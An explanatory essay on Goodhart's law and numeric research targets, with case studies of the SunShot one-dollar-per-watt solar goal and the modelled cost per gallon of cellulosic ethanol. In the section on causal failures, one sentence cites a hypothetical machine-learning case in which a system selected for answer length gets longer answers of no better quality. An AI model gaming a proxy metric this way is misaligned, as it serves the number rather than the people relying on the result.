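# Goodhart risks when quantitative targets define research missions

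## How a numeric target can misdirect research

A research mission is a programme of funded work with a stated aim. Some missions state the aim as a numeric target, which is a value that a metric should reach, usually by a given date. The metric stands for something harder to measure. A price of one dollar per watt, for instance, can stand for solar power cheap enough to spread without subsidy. Officials use the metric to choose projects, compare teams and declare success. A metric that tracked its purpose well enough while people only watched it may track that purpose badly once money depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

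Funders still have good reasons to want a number. It helps coordinate many teams, because a dozen laboratories working on separate parts of a device can each work out how much of the total improvement they must contribute. It also lets an official stop a weak project because it missed its milestone, without debating its promise again every year. A legislature that cannot judge the chemistry can see whether the price fell. Some of the need comes from size alone. Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that once a system grows beyond what one manager can keep in mind, somebody has to take measurements and write reports, and some of those reports will be numbers that trigger action.

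### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so each tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England, wrote that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

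At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper theory. He later added that an authority that has set a target acquires an interest in seeming to meet it, and may look away when the people it supervises manipulate the result. A research funder can therefore have as much reason as a laboratory to accept a flattering number.

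Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with the spread of audit through British universities. Her paraphrase is easier to remember than the original and much broader. It covers any measure, while Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities, one of which a policymaker hoped to change by acting on the other.

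The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea through the evaluation of social programmes, arguably before Goodhart. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) held that the more a quantitative indicator guides a society's decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. He called these "laws", in the plural, and they are separate claims, one that the indicator becomes less accurate and the other that the activity it measures gets worse.

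In one of Campbell's examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring attainment, and lesson time that could have gone to the subject went to test items. His other cases include Soviet factories that made only their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, when planners judged output by weight. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, so it shows that such corruption occurs but gives little indication of how often.

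These risks do not rule out targets altogether. Davies observes that Goodhart, given his job, could hardly have opposed targets in general, and offers two counterexamples to the popular version of the law. A thermostat measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working. On this reading, the lesson is to target the thing one cares about rather than a proxy believed to move with it, though Davies adds that even this does not stop people from gaming a system. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also credits metrics with improvements in medicine, public safety and education before discussing their failures.

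Research funders can seldom follow the smallpox example, because the benefit they want may arrive decades after the grant, in an industry that does not yet exist. A mission therefore usually has to target a substitute for that benefit. Manheim notes that when outcomes fall outside the observable period, intermediate results may have an unknown relationship to the final goal.

### Four ways a metric and its purpose come apart

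In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that are commonly grouped under that name. They call the true goal G and the metric M, and imagine a regulator (here, a funder) who cannot see G and so accepts whatever scores above a threshold on M.

The simplest mechanism is regressional. The metric equals the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M selects for both high G and lucky noise. If a drug programme advances the twenty compounds with the best scores in one noisy laboratory test, some will be good and others lucky, and their average score will fall when the test is repeated. If merit and error are normally distributed with the same spread, a compound that scores 40 points above the average will typically be only 20 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with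 any inexact metric, but it is fairly harmless, since the winners are still better than the rest on average and a funder who knows the size of the error can discount for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, therefore treats it as the easiest variant to beat.

That reassurance depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation with different kinds of error. When the error is normally distributed, the law is very weak. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, enormous errors are more common than enormous merit, and the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A funder looking for the most spectacular result in a field should therefore ask what kind of errors occur in that field. Small scatter in the readings does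 little damage, but an occasional wildly wrong figure, from a broken instrument or a mislabelled sample, can put the worst project at the top of the list.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wheat-breeding programme that selects for heavier ears, because they have always meant more grain, may produce plants whose stems collapse before harvest. This can happen because the funder's model was an approximation that worked well in the middle of the range but poorly at the edge. It can also happen because a different process takes over beyond some point, in which case even a correct account of the familiar range would have given no warning. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that the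 extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the change is sudden. Research missions are vulnerable to this problem because an ambitious target aims for a value nobody has reached, outside the range in which anyone has checked the metric.

Causal failures come from the funder's own intervention. Two things may be correlated because they share a cause, in which case increasing one directly does not increase the other. Suppose a funder notices that productive laboratories hold many seminars and starts to pay laboratories per seminar. If good staff were the source of both the seminars and the discoveries, the funder will get more seminars but no more discoveries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from machine learning, in which long answers tend to be good because informative answers are longer. A system that selects for length then gets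 longer answers of the same quality. Causal failures can also occur when the funder has misunderstood nothing. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a developer builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. A hospital that receives a fee for each patient it enrols in a clinical trial may enrol people who do not have the disease. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. There is better evidence from English hospitals that faced a target for emergency department waiting times. According to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled scheduled operations during the measurement period, while others held patients in ambulance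 queues until managers were sure of seeing them in time. These hospitals were gaming the target, which means raising the reported metric in ways that do not serve the purpose it stands for. Gaming need not involve false figures, since a hospital that cancelled operations could still report its emergency waits accurately.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together, and in a real programme they can be hard to tell apart. The distinction still matters in practice, because repeating a measurement will expose a lucky score but will do little about a metric that no longer measures what it used to.

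### When only part of the work has a number

Most research programmes have several goals, only some of which can be measured, and in these programmes a target can do harm even if the metric is perfectly accurate. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They started from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that appear on standardised tests.

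In a multitask principal-agent model, a principal pays an agent to divide effort among several tasks. The principal can represent a funder and the agent a laboratory. The principal's benefit depends on how much effort each task gets. In the version most relevant here, the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, so an hour on any task is equally tiring. The agent receives a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured output. If one task earns a positive rate and the other earns nothing because nobody can measure it, the agent gains by moving all effort to the paid task. To get both tasks done, the principal must set equal rates for them, which means paying a rate of zero on the measured task as well.

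Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the principal gets no benefit without it, the best linear contract (a fixed sum plus a rate on measured output) pays only the fixed sum, even when the agent does not mind risk. The proof assumes that agents will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it however the principal prefers.

The argument loses force when the tasks help each other. In a more general version, where the tasks need not be interchangeable, the best reward rate for the measured task rises with B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and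 the reward should be lower. If work on one makes the other easier, as when both need the same new instrument, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher. The harm a target does to an unmeasured quality therefore depends partly on how work on one task affects the difficulty of the other.

The Research Assessment Exercise, introduced in 1992, rated the research of British university departments, and the ratings affected their funding. In *Research assessment*, Jamrozik, Weller and Heller (2004) complained that research-led universities had become afraid to show too much interest in teaching, because teaching earned no points. Their complaint fits what the model predicts, but it is the opinion of three academics in a medical journal, not a measurement of teaching.

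In a simple numerical example, which is not from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a programme has 100 units of money. It spends m units on a quality that it measures and u on one that it does not, and the true value of the result is 10(√m + √u). Because of the square roots, each further unit spent on a quality adds less value than the one before.

| How the programme spends its 100 units | Measured part, 10√m | Unmeasured part, 10√u | True value |
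|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on each quality | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| All 100 on the measured quality | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 15 on each quality, 70 scattered on work that serves neither | 39 | 39 | 77 |

The even split gives the highest true value. If the funder now rewards m alone, and the money follows the reward, the measured part rises 41 percent, from 71 to 100, while the true value falls 29 percent, from 141 to 100. Someone who looks only at the metric would see only the gain. Most of the loss comes at the end of the shift, so a target that moves some of the money does much less damage than one that leaves the unmeasured part with none. A split of 80 to 20 is still worth 134, and a split of 90 to 10 is worth 126.

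The last row shows a case where the target helps. Suppose that the programme had no clear direction before the target was set, and that 70 of its 100 units went to work that improved neither quality. Its true value was 77. The same crude target raises that to 100, even though the programme still neglects the unmeasured quality. The break-even point is 25 units on each quality, so the target helps only if the programme was wasting more than half its money. This example departs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that unrewarded agents follow the principal's wishes. The departure seems reasonable for research, since scientists left to themselves have their own interests and the funder may not have made its wishes clear.

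The target also improves on the scattered programme only if each quality has value without the other. If the unmeasured quality had been essential, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal result, devoting everything to the measured one would have produced nothing of value, and it would have been better to leave the scattered programme alone. A cheap device that breaks within a week is close to this case, while one that is merely ugly is still useful. Judging a real target therefore requires working out whether the quality it leaves out is essential.

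### Three questions and a test of blame

The theory suggests three things to look for in the record of any mission with a number at its centre.

A numeric target can shift a programme's research portfolio, which is the set of projects it funds and the share of money each kind of work receives. A deadline is likely to favour incremental work, which improves an established approach in small, predictable steps, over ideas that might do more for the programme's purpose but would not improve the metric in time. Budgets and grant lists can show such a shift more reliably than people's memories.

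A shift in spending does not necessarily harm an unmeasured quality. That quality may improve as a by-product, or another funder may pay for it. Showing harm requires evidence about the quality itself, such as devices that failed early or findings that other laboratories could not reproduce.

To judge whether reported progress was inflated, we compare the figure the programme announced with what an independent check found or what users got in practice. We count progress as inflated if the figure was false, or if it was true but obtained under conditions that nobody would meet outside the laboratory.

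In the numerical example, the answer to all three questions is yes for both the well-run programme, which spent 50 units on each quality, and the scattered programme. The scattered programme's money moved to one quality, its unmeasured part fell from 39 to zero, and its metric rose by 158 percent while its true value rose by 29 percent. But the target damaged the well-run programme and improved the scattered one. The three questions can therefore establish that a target distorted research, but not that the research would have been better without it.

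Judging whether a target misdirected research requires knowing what would have happened had the funder set no target. Campbell began his paper by noting that often nobody can tell whether a project had any effect, because so many other changes were under way and would have happened anyway. He described an American school programme evaluated by a team of anthropologists. They arrived after it had started, so they had no earlier period to compare it with, and they were not due to study any similar school system without the programme. He doubted that they could work out how much of what they saw was caused by the programme.

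A target may not have caused the changes that follow it, good or bad. A price may fall on schedule because manufacturers abroad were already cutting it, and a field may abandon its riskier ideas because they had stopped working. In such cases the target deserves little of the credit or blame. Funders almost never assign targets to programmes at random, so the evidence has to come from rougher comparisons: the trend before the target, a similar field or country that had none, or the plans that officials set aside when they adopted it. Each of these can mislead, because a field that received a target may have been about to advance anyway, or may have been so stuck that its funders had grown desperate.

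## SunShot and the one-dollar-per-watt solar target

On 4 February 2011 the U.S. Department of Energy launched the SunShot Initiative to cut the total cost of solar energy by 75 percent before the end of the decade. For a utility-scale plant, meaning a large one that feeds the grid, the target was about $1 per watt or $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, according to the department's *The SunShot Initiative*. The per-watt figure is the cost of building and installing a plant for each watt of its maximum output, and the per-kilowatt-hour figure is the cost of the electricity it produces. The department expected solar power at these prices to compete without subsidies.

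On 12 September 2017, the U.S. Department of Energy announced that the utility-scale target had been met three years early, at an average price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (*Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal*). The department had calculated this price rather than averaged it from real bills, a practice that matters more in the case of cellulosic ethanol. The calculation left out subsidies and assumed the average climate of Kansas City, Missouri, according to Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot's $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar*.

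Data from actual plants broadly support the claim, at least for large installations. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) reports that installed costs, adjusted for inflation, fell 73 percent between 2010 and 2024, close to SunShot's 75 percent. Electricity from the newest plants cost 6.0 cents per kilowatt-hour before tax credits, up by a quarter since 2022, partly because of higher financing costs. The Department of Energy paid for this study too, but the data come largely from plant owners' filings to federal agencies.

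### What happened to the research budget

The department ran SunShot through its Solar Energy Technologies Office. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *The Future of Solar Energy* (2015), core technology programmes for photovoltaics (panels that turn light directly into current) and solar-thermal power (mirrors that collect heat to drive a turbine) fell from 80 percent of the office's budget in 2010 to 33 percent in 2015. The money moved to connecting solar plants to the grid, cutting installation and paperwork costs, and making manufacturers more competitive. The office spread its remaining money for photovoltaic research across cell types that had mostly been under development for some time.

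The MIT group agreed that installation costs had to come down but objected that the office wanted to achieve this with existing panels, which were rigid sheets of cells under glass in a metal frame. The group considered this approach "too conservative and unduly short term". Manufacturers already had good commercial reasons to improve those panels. If someone developed a light, flexible panel that needed no heavy mounting, many of the savings on installing the old kind would become irrelevant. The group wanted much more of the budget to go to risky new materials, most of which had little chance of lowering the price by 2020.

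SunShot's planners had originally hoped the target would encourage this kind of research. The U.S. Department of Energy's *$1/W Photovoltaic Systems* (2010), a discussion paper written six months before the launch, argued that the technologies then in mass production were close to their limits. It said a dollar per watt would take "dramatically new ideas", probably including cells that manufacturers could deposit on thin metal or plastic without glass. Then ordinary silicon panels became much cheaper, and by 2015 the easiest route to the target was to use those panels and reduce the cost of everything around them. The target that had seemed to require radical research in 2010 now favoured incremental work, because it had come within reach of the existing technology.

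The shift has a reasonable defence, much of it from the MIT study itself. The MIT Energy Initiative attributed the shift to falling panel prices. Panels cost $0.60 to $0.70 per watt by then, close to SunShot's goal of $0.50 to $0.55 for that component, while everything else made up some 65 percent of the price of a utility-scale plant. A funder without a numeric target might well have moved its money in the same direction. The budget figures also cover only one office and leave out basic solar research that other parts of the department supported. The department's budget request for 2016 proposed a large increase in photovoltaic research, which the MIT group welcomed as a reversal of the trend.

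Because SunShot's target covered the price of the whole installed system, slow permitting became as legitimate a research problem as a poor cell. A target for cell efficiency would have given the department's officials no reason to care about building permits. But the installed-price target also gave them little reason to fund a material that might be ready in 2035.

It is harder to show that the neglected research suffered. The most promising new materials of the period were the perovskites, a family of crystals that can make efficient cells in very thin layers. Their record efficiency passed 20 percent between 2011 and 2015, a rate of improvement that the MIT group called unprecedented. The field as a whole was therefore advancing quickly while the American office cut the share of its budget for core technology. According to Physics Today's *The cost of solar energy production has plunged*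 (2021), the department later awarded $40 million to 22 perovskite projects, when the cells still lasted only months. Earlier American funding might have helped to solve that problem sooner, but the record does not show whether it would have.

### How long a plant lasts

A price per watt measures what a buyer pays for a plant's maximum output on the day it opens. It leaves out how many years the plant will run, how quickly its panels lose power, how much sun the site gets, and what repairs and borrowing cost. The 2010 discussion paper set some conditions besides the price, including abundant materials, recyclable parts and compliance with safety and environmental standards, but its summary of the objective included no minimum lifetime.

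SunShot's other figure, 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, covers more of this. It is a levelized cost, the constant price per kilowatt-hour that would pay back everything a plant costs over its life, including interest. If we ignore running costs, we can calculate it by assuming that the owner borrows the price of the plant and repays it in equal yearly instalments over the plant's life. Each borrowed dollar requires a yearly payment of r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where r is the interest rate and n is the plant's life in years. The levelized cost is the total yearly payment divided by the yearly output.

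Two hypothetical plants both borrow at 7 percent and run at an average of a quarter of full power, so each watt of capacity yields 2.19 kilowatt-hours a year.

| | Cheaper plant | More durable plant |
|---|---|---|
| Price per watt | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| Life | 15 years | 30 years |
| Yearly payment per watt | 11.0 cents | 8.9 cents |
| Capital cost per kilowatt-hour | 5.0 cents | 4.0 cents |

Only the cheaper plant meets a target of a dollar per watt, although the more durable plant's electricity costs a fifth less. The durable plant could cost up to $1.36 per watt before its electricity became more expensive. Doubling the lifetime justifies only this 36 percent premium because, at 7 percent interest, income that arrives after year 15 is worth little today.

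The U.S. Department of Energy understood this trade-off. Its halfway review, *On the Path to SunShot*, gave a more extreme example for a household system with highly efficient panels. If the system lasted 50 years and its panels lost 0.2 percent of their power a year, it could meet SunShot's cost goal with panels at almost $1.20 per watt. If it lasted 10 years and its panels lost 2 percent a year, the panels would have to be free to meet the goal.

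A goal in cents per kilowatt-hour therefore protects durability better than one in dollars per watt, but only if the assumed lifetime is right. Nobody can observe the lifetime of a plant that opened last year. Seel and colleagues estimate levelized cost from each plant's actual construction cost, but take its expected life and rate of decline from industry averages. If a manufacturer saves money by making a weaker panel, the reported levelized cost falls at once, and it may be years before anyone corrects the assumption.

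### When the power arrives

Even when calculated with the right lifetime, levelized cost gives every kilowatt-hour the same weight. The MIT Energy Initiative called it "an inadequate measure" of whether solar power can compete, because the value of the electricity depends on the market where the owner sells it. Solar plants in the same region produce most of their power around midday. The first few replace expensive power on hot afternoons. As more open, they lower the midday price and compete mainly with each other, while other sources must still meet demand after sunset. Each new plant then earns less than the one before, even if it costs the same to build.

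Sivaram and Kann, in *Why Solar Will Need to Cost 25¢ Per Watt by 2050* (2016), call this value deflation. They drew on earlier studies suggesting that solar power would lose roughly 70 percent of its value by the time it supplied 30 percent of electricity. If a plant at $1.00 per watt can compete while solar power is rare, a plant built when solar reaches that share would have to cost about $0.30 per watt. They proposed a target of $0.25. Batteries could move some of the midday power to the evening, but they did not expect storage to solve the problem. In a California study they cited, storage costs 80 percent below the standard projection reduced the loss of value by only about a third.

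Sivaram and Kann's proposal would make the existing target stricter to allow for something it doesn't measure, the falling value of midday power. It would still give no credit to a plant that delivered power in the evening. Such a plant might be worth building at a dollar per watt and would still miss the target by a wide margin. Sivaram and Kann did warn the industry against racing to make silicon cheaper while ignoring the alternatives, and the MIT group had told the department something similar a year earlier.

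The department's own review found a similar problem. If California's grid could not easily adjust its other power stations, raising solar power from 10 to 20 percent of yearly demand would increase the cost of each additional unit of solar power from 6 cents to almost 11. Operators would have to curtail solar plants, meaning reduce their output, on sunny days when the grid could not use it all. The department thought more storage and more flexible demand could keep solar power competitive up to at least a 25 percent share.

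Solar's share in California has since reached about 30 percent. Seel and colleagues estimate that solar power there was worth 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. A plant that exactly met SunShot's target of 6 cents would have produced electricity worth less than a third of its cost. The national average was 3.2 cents, down from 4.8 a year earlier, though the researchers attribute that fall partly to cheaper natural gas and a milder summer. The figures fit the direction of Sivaram and Kann's forecast, but they do not test the 70 percent figure. Doing so would require knowing what Californian solar power would be worth today if it were still rare.

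Curtailment has also grown. According to S&P Global (2025), California's grid operator curtailed 3.2 million megawatt-hours of solar output in 2024, 27 percent more than the year before. The same analysis forecasts that in 2035 planners will be able to count on only 4 percent of a solar plant's capacity when the grid is short of power, down from 38 percent in 2026. Almost 166 gigawatts of panels would then contribute only 7 gigawatts.

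Developers have responded by adding batteries. Seel and colleagues report that 93 percent of the solar capacity waiting for a grid connection in California includes them. In 2024 batteries added 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost of a solar plant before tax credits, bringing the total to 8.7 cents. *Solar & Storage Operations* modelled 280 such plants, about 95 percent of the American total, and concluded that the combination can pay for itself in wholesale markets, though the plants need better forecasting and incentives to deliver their full value to the grid (summarized in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026). Storage is therefore workable, but it brings back a good part of the cost that SunShot was meant to remove.

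After meeting the target, the U.S. Department of Energy began to account for when solar plants can supply power. In *The SunShot Goals* (2018), it set a target of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for photovoltaics by 2030 but a separate target of 5 cents for solar-thermal plants with storage, accepting a higher price because they can supply power on demand. In 2021 it lowered the 2030 photovoltaic target to 2 cents to leave room for the cost of storage, according to Physics Today. This second change was the kind of correction Sivaram and Kann had proposed.

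### Cheaper panels and broken glass

If pressure on the price per watt makes panels less durable, tests of the panels should show it. Kiwa PVEL, a commercial laboratory in California, runs harsher tests on panels than certification requires, including 600 cycles of heating and cooling instead of 200. In *The 2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026), the laboratory reported that 87 percent of manufacturers had at least one failure. The figure was 83 percent in 2025 and 66 percent in 2024, according to PV Tech's *Record 83% module test failure in Kiwa PVEL's 2025 Module Reliability Scorecard* (2025). It was about 50 percent four years before the 2025 edition.

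These percentages overstate how unreliable a typical panel is. A single failure in any of several tests counts against a manufacturer, and a company that submits many designs has more chances to fail. Some results also improved. In the 2026 edition, 83 percent of designs lost less than 2 percent of their power in the heating and cooling test, up from 71 percent the year before. The growing problems are mechanical, mainly breaking glass and layers that peel apart.

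Manufacturers used to cover a panel with one sheet of tempered glass 3.2 millimetres thick. Many now use two 2-millimetre sheets that are strengthened with heat but not fully tempered. pv magazine's *CEA recommendations for mitigating glass breakage* (2025) attributes the change to lower material costs, slimmer panels and the spread of designs that also collect light from behind. Thin glass has a thinner treated layer protecting its surface, so it can break from a small flaw that a thick sheet would survive. When Kiwa PVEL fired 45-millimetre balls of ice at panels, 61 percent of those with two thin sheets broke, against 7 percent of those with thicker glass. In the laboratory's mechanical test, 17.9 percent of large panels with frames under 35 millimetres thick broke, against 6.9 percent of those with thicker frames.

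Reports from working plants are consistent with this. In *Tough Break* (2024), a National Renewable Energy Laboratory study, Silverman, Palmiotti and colleagues described glass breaking differently and more often than it had five years earlier, and thought that no single design change was to blame. PV Tech's *New tests needed to explain high breakage rates* covers a report that cites breakage of up to 10 percent at recent plants with thin double-glass panels. At one site, half the panels broke within nine months. These are the cases that came to investigators' attention, so they do not give an industry-wide breakage rate.

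Neither buyers nor manufacturers seem to have a strong enough reason to stop the move to thinner glass. NREL's *Growing Panes* (2025) reports that current certification tests appear to miss these early failures, and that buyers either lack information about reliability or cannot give it priority. Buyers who cannot tell a sturdy panel from a fragile one have little reason to pay extra for the sturdy one, so a manufacturer that keeps the thicker glass will lose orders to one that does not.

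SunShot deserves little of the blame for this. The increase in breakage that Silverman and colleagues describe came mostly after the department had declared its target met. Manufacturers sell these panels worldwide, and their customers would compare prices per watt even if no American agency had set a target in that unit. The department also continued to support research on durability. Its solar office helped to fund *Tough Break* through a consortium on durable panels, which also supports DuraMAT's *Large Module Glass Resilience*, a project to forecast how well the glass in very large panels will last. The broken glass shows that a low price per watt can hide a weaker product, but the pressure to lower that price came mainly from competition between manufacturers.

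### Whether prices would have fallen anyway

Global competition may explain most of the fall in solar prices. The 2010 discussion paper allows an unusually direct check, because it forecast the price without a new programme. It expected a utility-scale plant to cost $2.20 per watt by 2016, with $1.05 for panels and $1.15 for everything else. When the price fell below a dollar per watt in 2017, SunShot seemed to have beaten that forecast by a wide margin.

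The cost breakdown is less flattering to the programme. In 2015 the MIT group estimated that a typical utility-scale plant cost $1.80 per watt, including $0.65 for panels. The remaining $1.15 was exactly what the department had forecast for non-panel costs in 2016 without SunShot. The two estimates used different methods, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that nearly all of the unexpected saving in SunShot's first four years came from panels, whose price depended on a world market.

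The comparison looks better for SunShot after 2015. If a whole plant cost less than a dollar per watt in 2017, everything except the panels must have cost well below the forecast of $1.15. The programme had concentrated its money on these other costs and may have caused some of the saving. But developers were also building larger plants, which cost less per watt, and more efficient panels need less land, racking and labour for the same output.

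Small solar installations use much the same panels as large plants, at much the same price, but the MIT group estimated that other costs made up about 85 percent of the price of a household system. Power Magazine's *U.S. Utility-Scale PV Meets Subsidy-Free Price Target Three Years Early* gives SunShot's separate targets for these installations as 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for homes and 7 cents for businesses. When the department celebrated meeting its target for large plants in 2017, the figures for homes and businesses were 16 and 11 cents, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017). In 2021 they were still 12.8 and 9 cents. The programme met its target early for large plants, where cheap panels helped most, but missed its targets for smaller systems, which benefited least from them. This does not prove that its work on installation costs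 failed, since those costs depend on thousands of local authorities and utilities and might have been higher without it.

Informed observers disagree about how much SunShot contributed. Sivaram and Kann called it "instrumental" in reducing American solar costs. John Rogers of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Physics Today that tax policy in the 2009 economic stimulus had started a cycle in which higher demand increased supply, lowered costs and raised demand again. In its 2017 announcement, the department itself credited the success largely to cheaper photovoltaic hardware. On this evidence, most of the fall in panel prices would have happened without SunShot. The program probably sped up the fall in the other costs of large plants, but nobody has measured by how much.

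## Cellulosic ethanol and the modelled cost per gallon

Most American fuel ethanol comes from the starch in corn kernels. Cellulosic ethanol comes from stalks, leaves, wood and other tough plant matter, which is cheap and abundant but holds its sugars in fibres that yeast cannot digest. In 2007 Congress required fuel suppliers to use 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel a year by 2022, although no commercial refinery was making any yet.

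The Department of Energy concentrated on corn stover, which is all of the corn plant above the ground except the kernels. Hot dilute acid breaks down one of its fibres, hemicellulose, into a sugar called xylose. Enzymes then break down the cellulose into glucose, and microbes ferment both sugars into ethanol. The ethanol plant burns what is left for heat and electricity.

The department's cost target came from a design for a hypothetical plant. *Lignocellulosic Biomass to Ethanol Process Design and Economics* (Aden, Ruth and colleagues, 2002), a study led by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), estimated that ethanol would cost $1.07 per gallon if research met a list of technical goals by 2012. In 2006 President George W. Bush promised to make cellulosic ethanol competitive within six years, and $1.07 became the measure of that promise. The department and the laboratory formally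 adopted the 2012 goal in 2007, according to *Integrated Cellulosic Ethanol Production* (Schell, 2013).

### From $1.07 to $2.15

The target cost per gallon doubled before anyone met it. In *Biochemical Production of Ethanol from Corn Stover*, Aden (2008) raised it from $1.07 to $1.33, adding 14 cents for inflation and 12 cents for more expensive stover. The department later used $1.49. Humbird, Davis and colleagues (2011) redesigned the plant with an engineering firm and arrived at $2.15 in *Process Design and Economics for Biochemical Conversion of Lignocellulosic Biomass to Ethanol*.

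Most of the last increase came from correcting optimistic assumptions. Additional equipment added 30 cents. Another 22 cents came from modelling how the plant would make its own enzymes instead of assuming a purchase price, as the earlier design had. The stover added 8 cents. The 2002 design had relied on nine carefully handled samples, whose fibre content was close to the highest later found in 508 samples from eight states. More typical stover gave less ethanol per ton.

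These revisions made the estimate more realistic, and the laboratory published the reasons for them. But the target the department met in 2012 was two-thirds higher than the original, even after adjusting for inflation.

The revisions also show how strongly the reported cost depended on the model. Aden had calculated a cost of $2.43 for 2007. Humbird and colleagues applied the new design and updated prices to the same year's conversion results and got $3.53. That $1.10 increase is larger than the 86 cents by which the modelled cost fell between 2007 and 2010.

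### How the laboratory calculated progress

Each year the laboratory published a "state of technology" estimate, which expressed its latest experimental results as a cost per gallon. In 2007, for example, researchers treated stover with acid in a two-litre reactor and converted 75 percent of its xylan, the main component of hemicellulose, into xylose, compared with the 63 percent used in the 2005 estimate. They also found that neutralizing the acid with ammonia instead of lime cut xylose loss at that step from 13 to 1.8 percent.

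Aden entered these yields into a computer simulation of a full-sized plant. The simulation calculated how much material and energy would pass through every stage, which determined the size of the tanks, pumps and boilers. Analysts priced the equipment by scaling suppliers' quotes to the required size, then added the costs of construction, wages and chemicals. They then found the lowest price per gallon at which the plant's owners would earn 10 percent a year after tax over its life. This minimum selling price is the fuel counterpart of the levelized cost used for solar power. For 2007 it came to $2.43, down from $2.52.

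The calculation assumed an "nth plant", one built after several others with the same technology were already running well. It therefore left out the long start-ups, oversized equipment and expensive financing that the first plant of its kind usually involves. Humbird and colleagues justified this by arguing that such costs would overshadow the effect of research advances. That is a good reason for leaving them out when comparing two enzymes, because construction problems are not evidence of which enzyme is better.

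Besides making comparisons, the laboratory's managers used the modelled cost to help the department judge research proposals that claimed to lower costs. According to the Department of Energy (2016), a project on integrating the process steps was measured against yearly yield and cost targets. Some useful work was not reflected in the number. Aden noted that better analytical methods and a better understanding of enzymes were hard to express as process improvements in the model, though he expected them to reduce costs later.

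### Measured yields and assumed reliability

The experiments measured how much sugar and ethanol the process yielded and how much acid, ammonia and enzyme it needed. Some measurements came from laboratory equipment and others from a pilot plant that handled about a ton of stover a day. The modelled plant would take 2,205 tons a day.

Almost everything else was an assumption. The analysts assumed a plant life of 30 years, a start-up period of three months, loans at 8 percent, and an uptime of 96 percent, or 8,410 hours a year. Humbird and colleagues warned that such assumptions "carry a large uncertainty". They tested how changes in fifteen inputs, from acid concentration to the price of the whole plant, affected the cost, but they did not include uptime.

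The model already assumed 96 percent uptime, so research on reliability could lower the modelled cost by only about 4 cents a gallon, even if the plant never stopped. A better enzyme or a higher sugar yield could save much more, so a manager who followed the model would have funded work on those instead.

The model also left out most of the difficulty of handling stover. Real stover varies with weather, soil, harvest and time in storage. The 2002 design had included a yard where workers received, washed and milled the bales. From 2007 the laboratory included this work in the feedstock price, which it now defined as the price of stover delivered to the first reactor in the right form.

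In the 2011 design, a separate depot mills the stover to a uniform size and sends twelve truckloads an hour to the plant. Humbird and colleagues priced the unloading equipment, conveyors and storage domes at $24 million installed, but left them out of the plant's capital cost because the feedstock price of $58.50 a ton was supposed to cover them. That feedstock price was a research target for 2012. The cost estimate did not allow for conveyors or feeders jamming often enough to stop the plant for weeks.

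The Department of Energy reported that it increased spending on feedstock between fiscal 2007 and 2010 and supported five industrial-scale projects on harvesting and transport. But this work counted toward its cost target mainly through a lower price per ton, even though cheap stover can still clog a reactor.

### The announcement and the first plants

The Department of Energy reached its goal in September 2012. Its *2012 Cellulosic Ethanol Success* (2014) reported a "modeled nth plant cost" of about $2 per gallon, 77 percent less than in 2001. The modelled cost was $2.15 for the stover process and $2.05 for a separate process that turned wood into gas.

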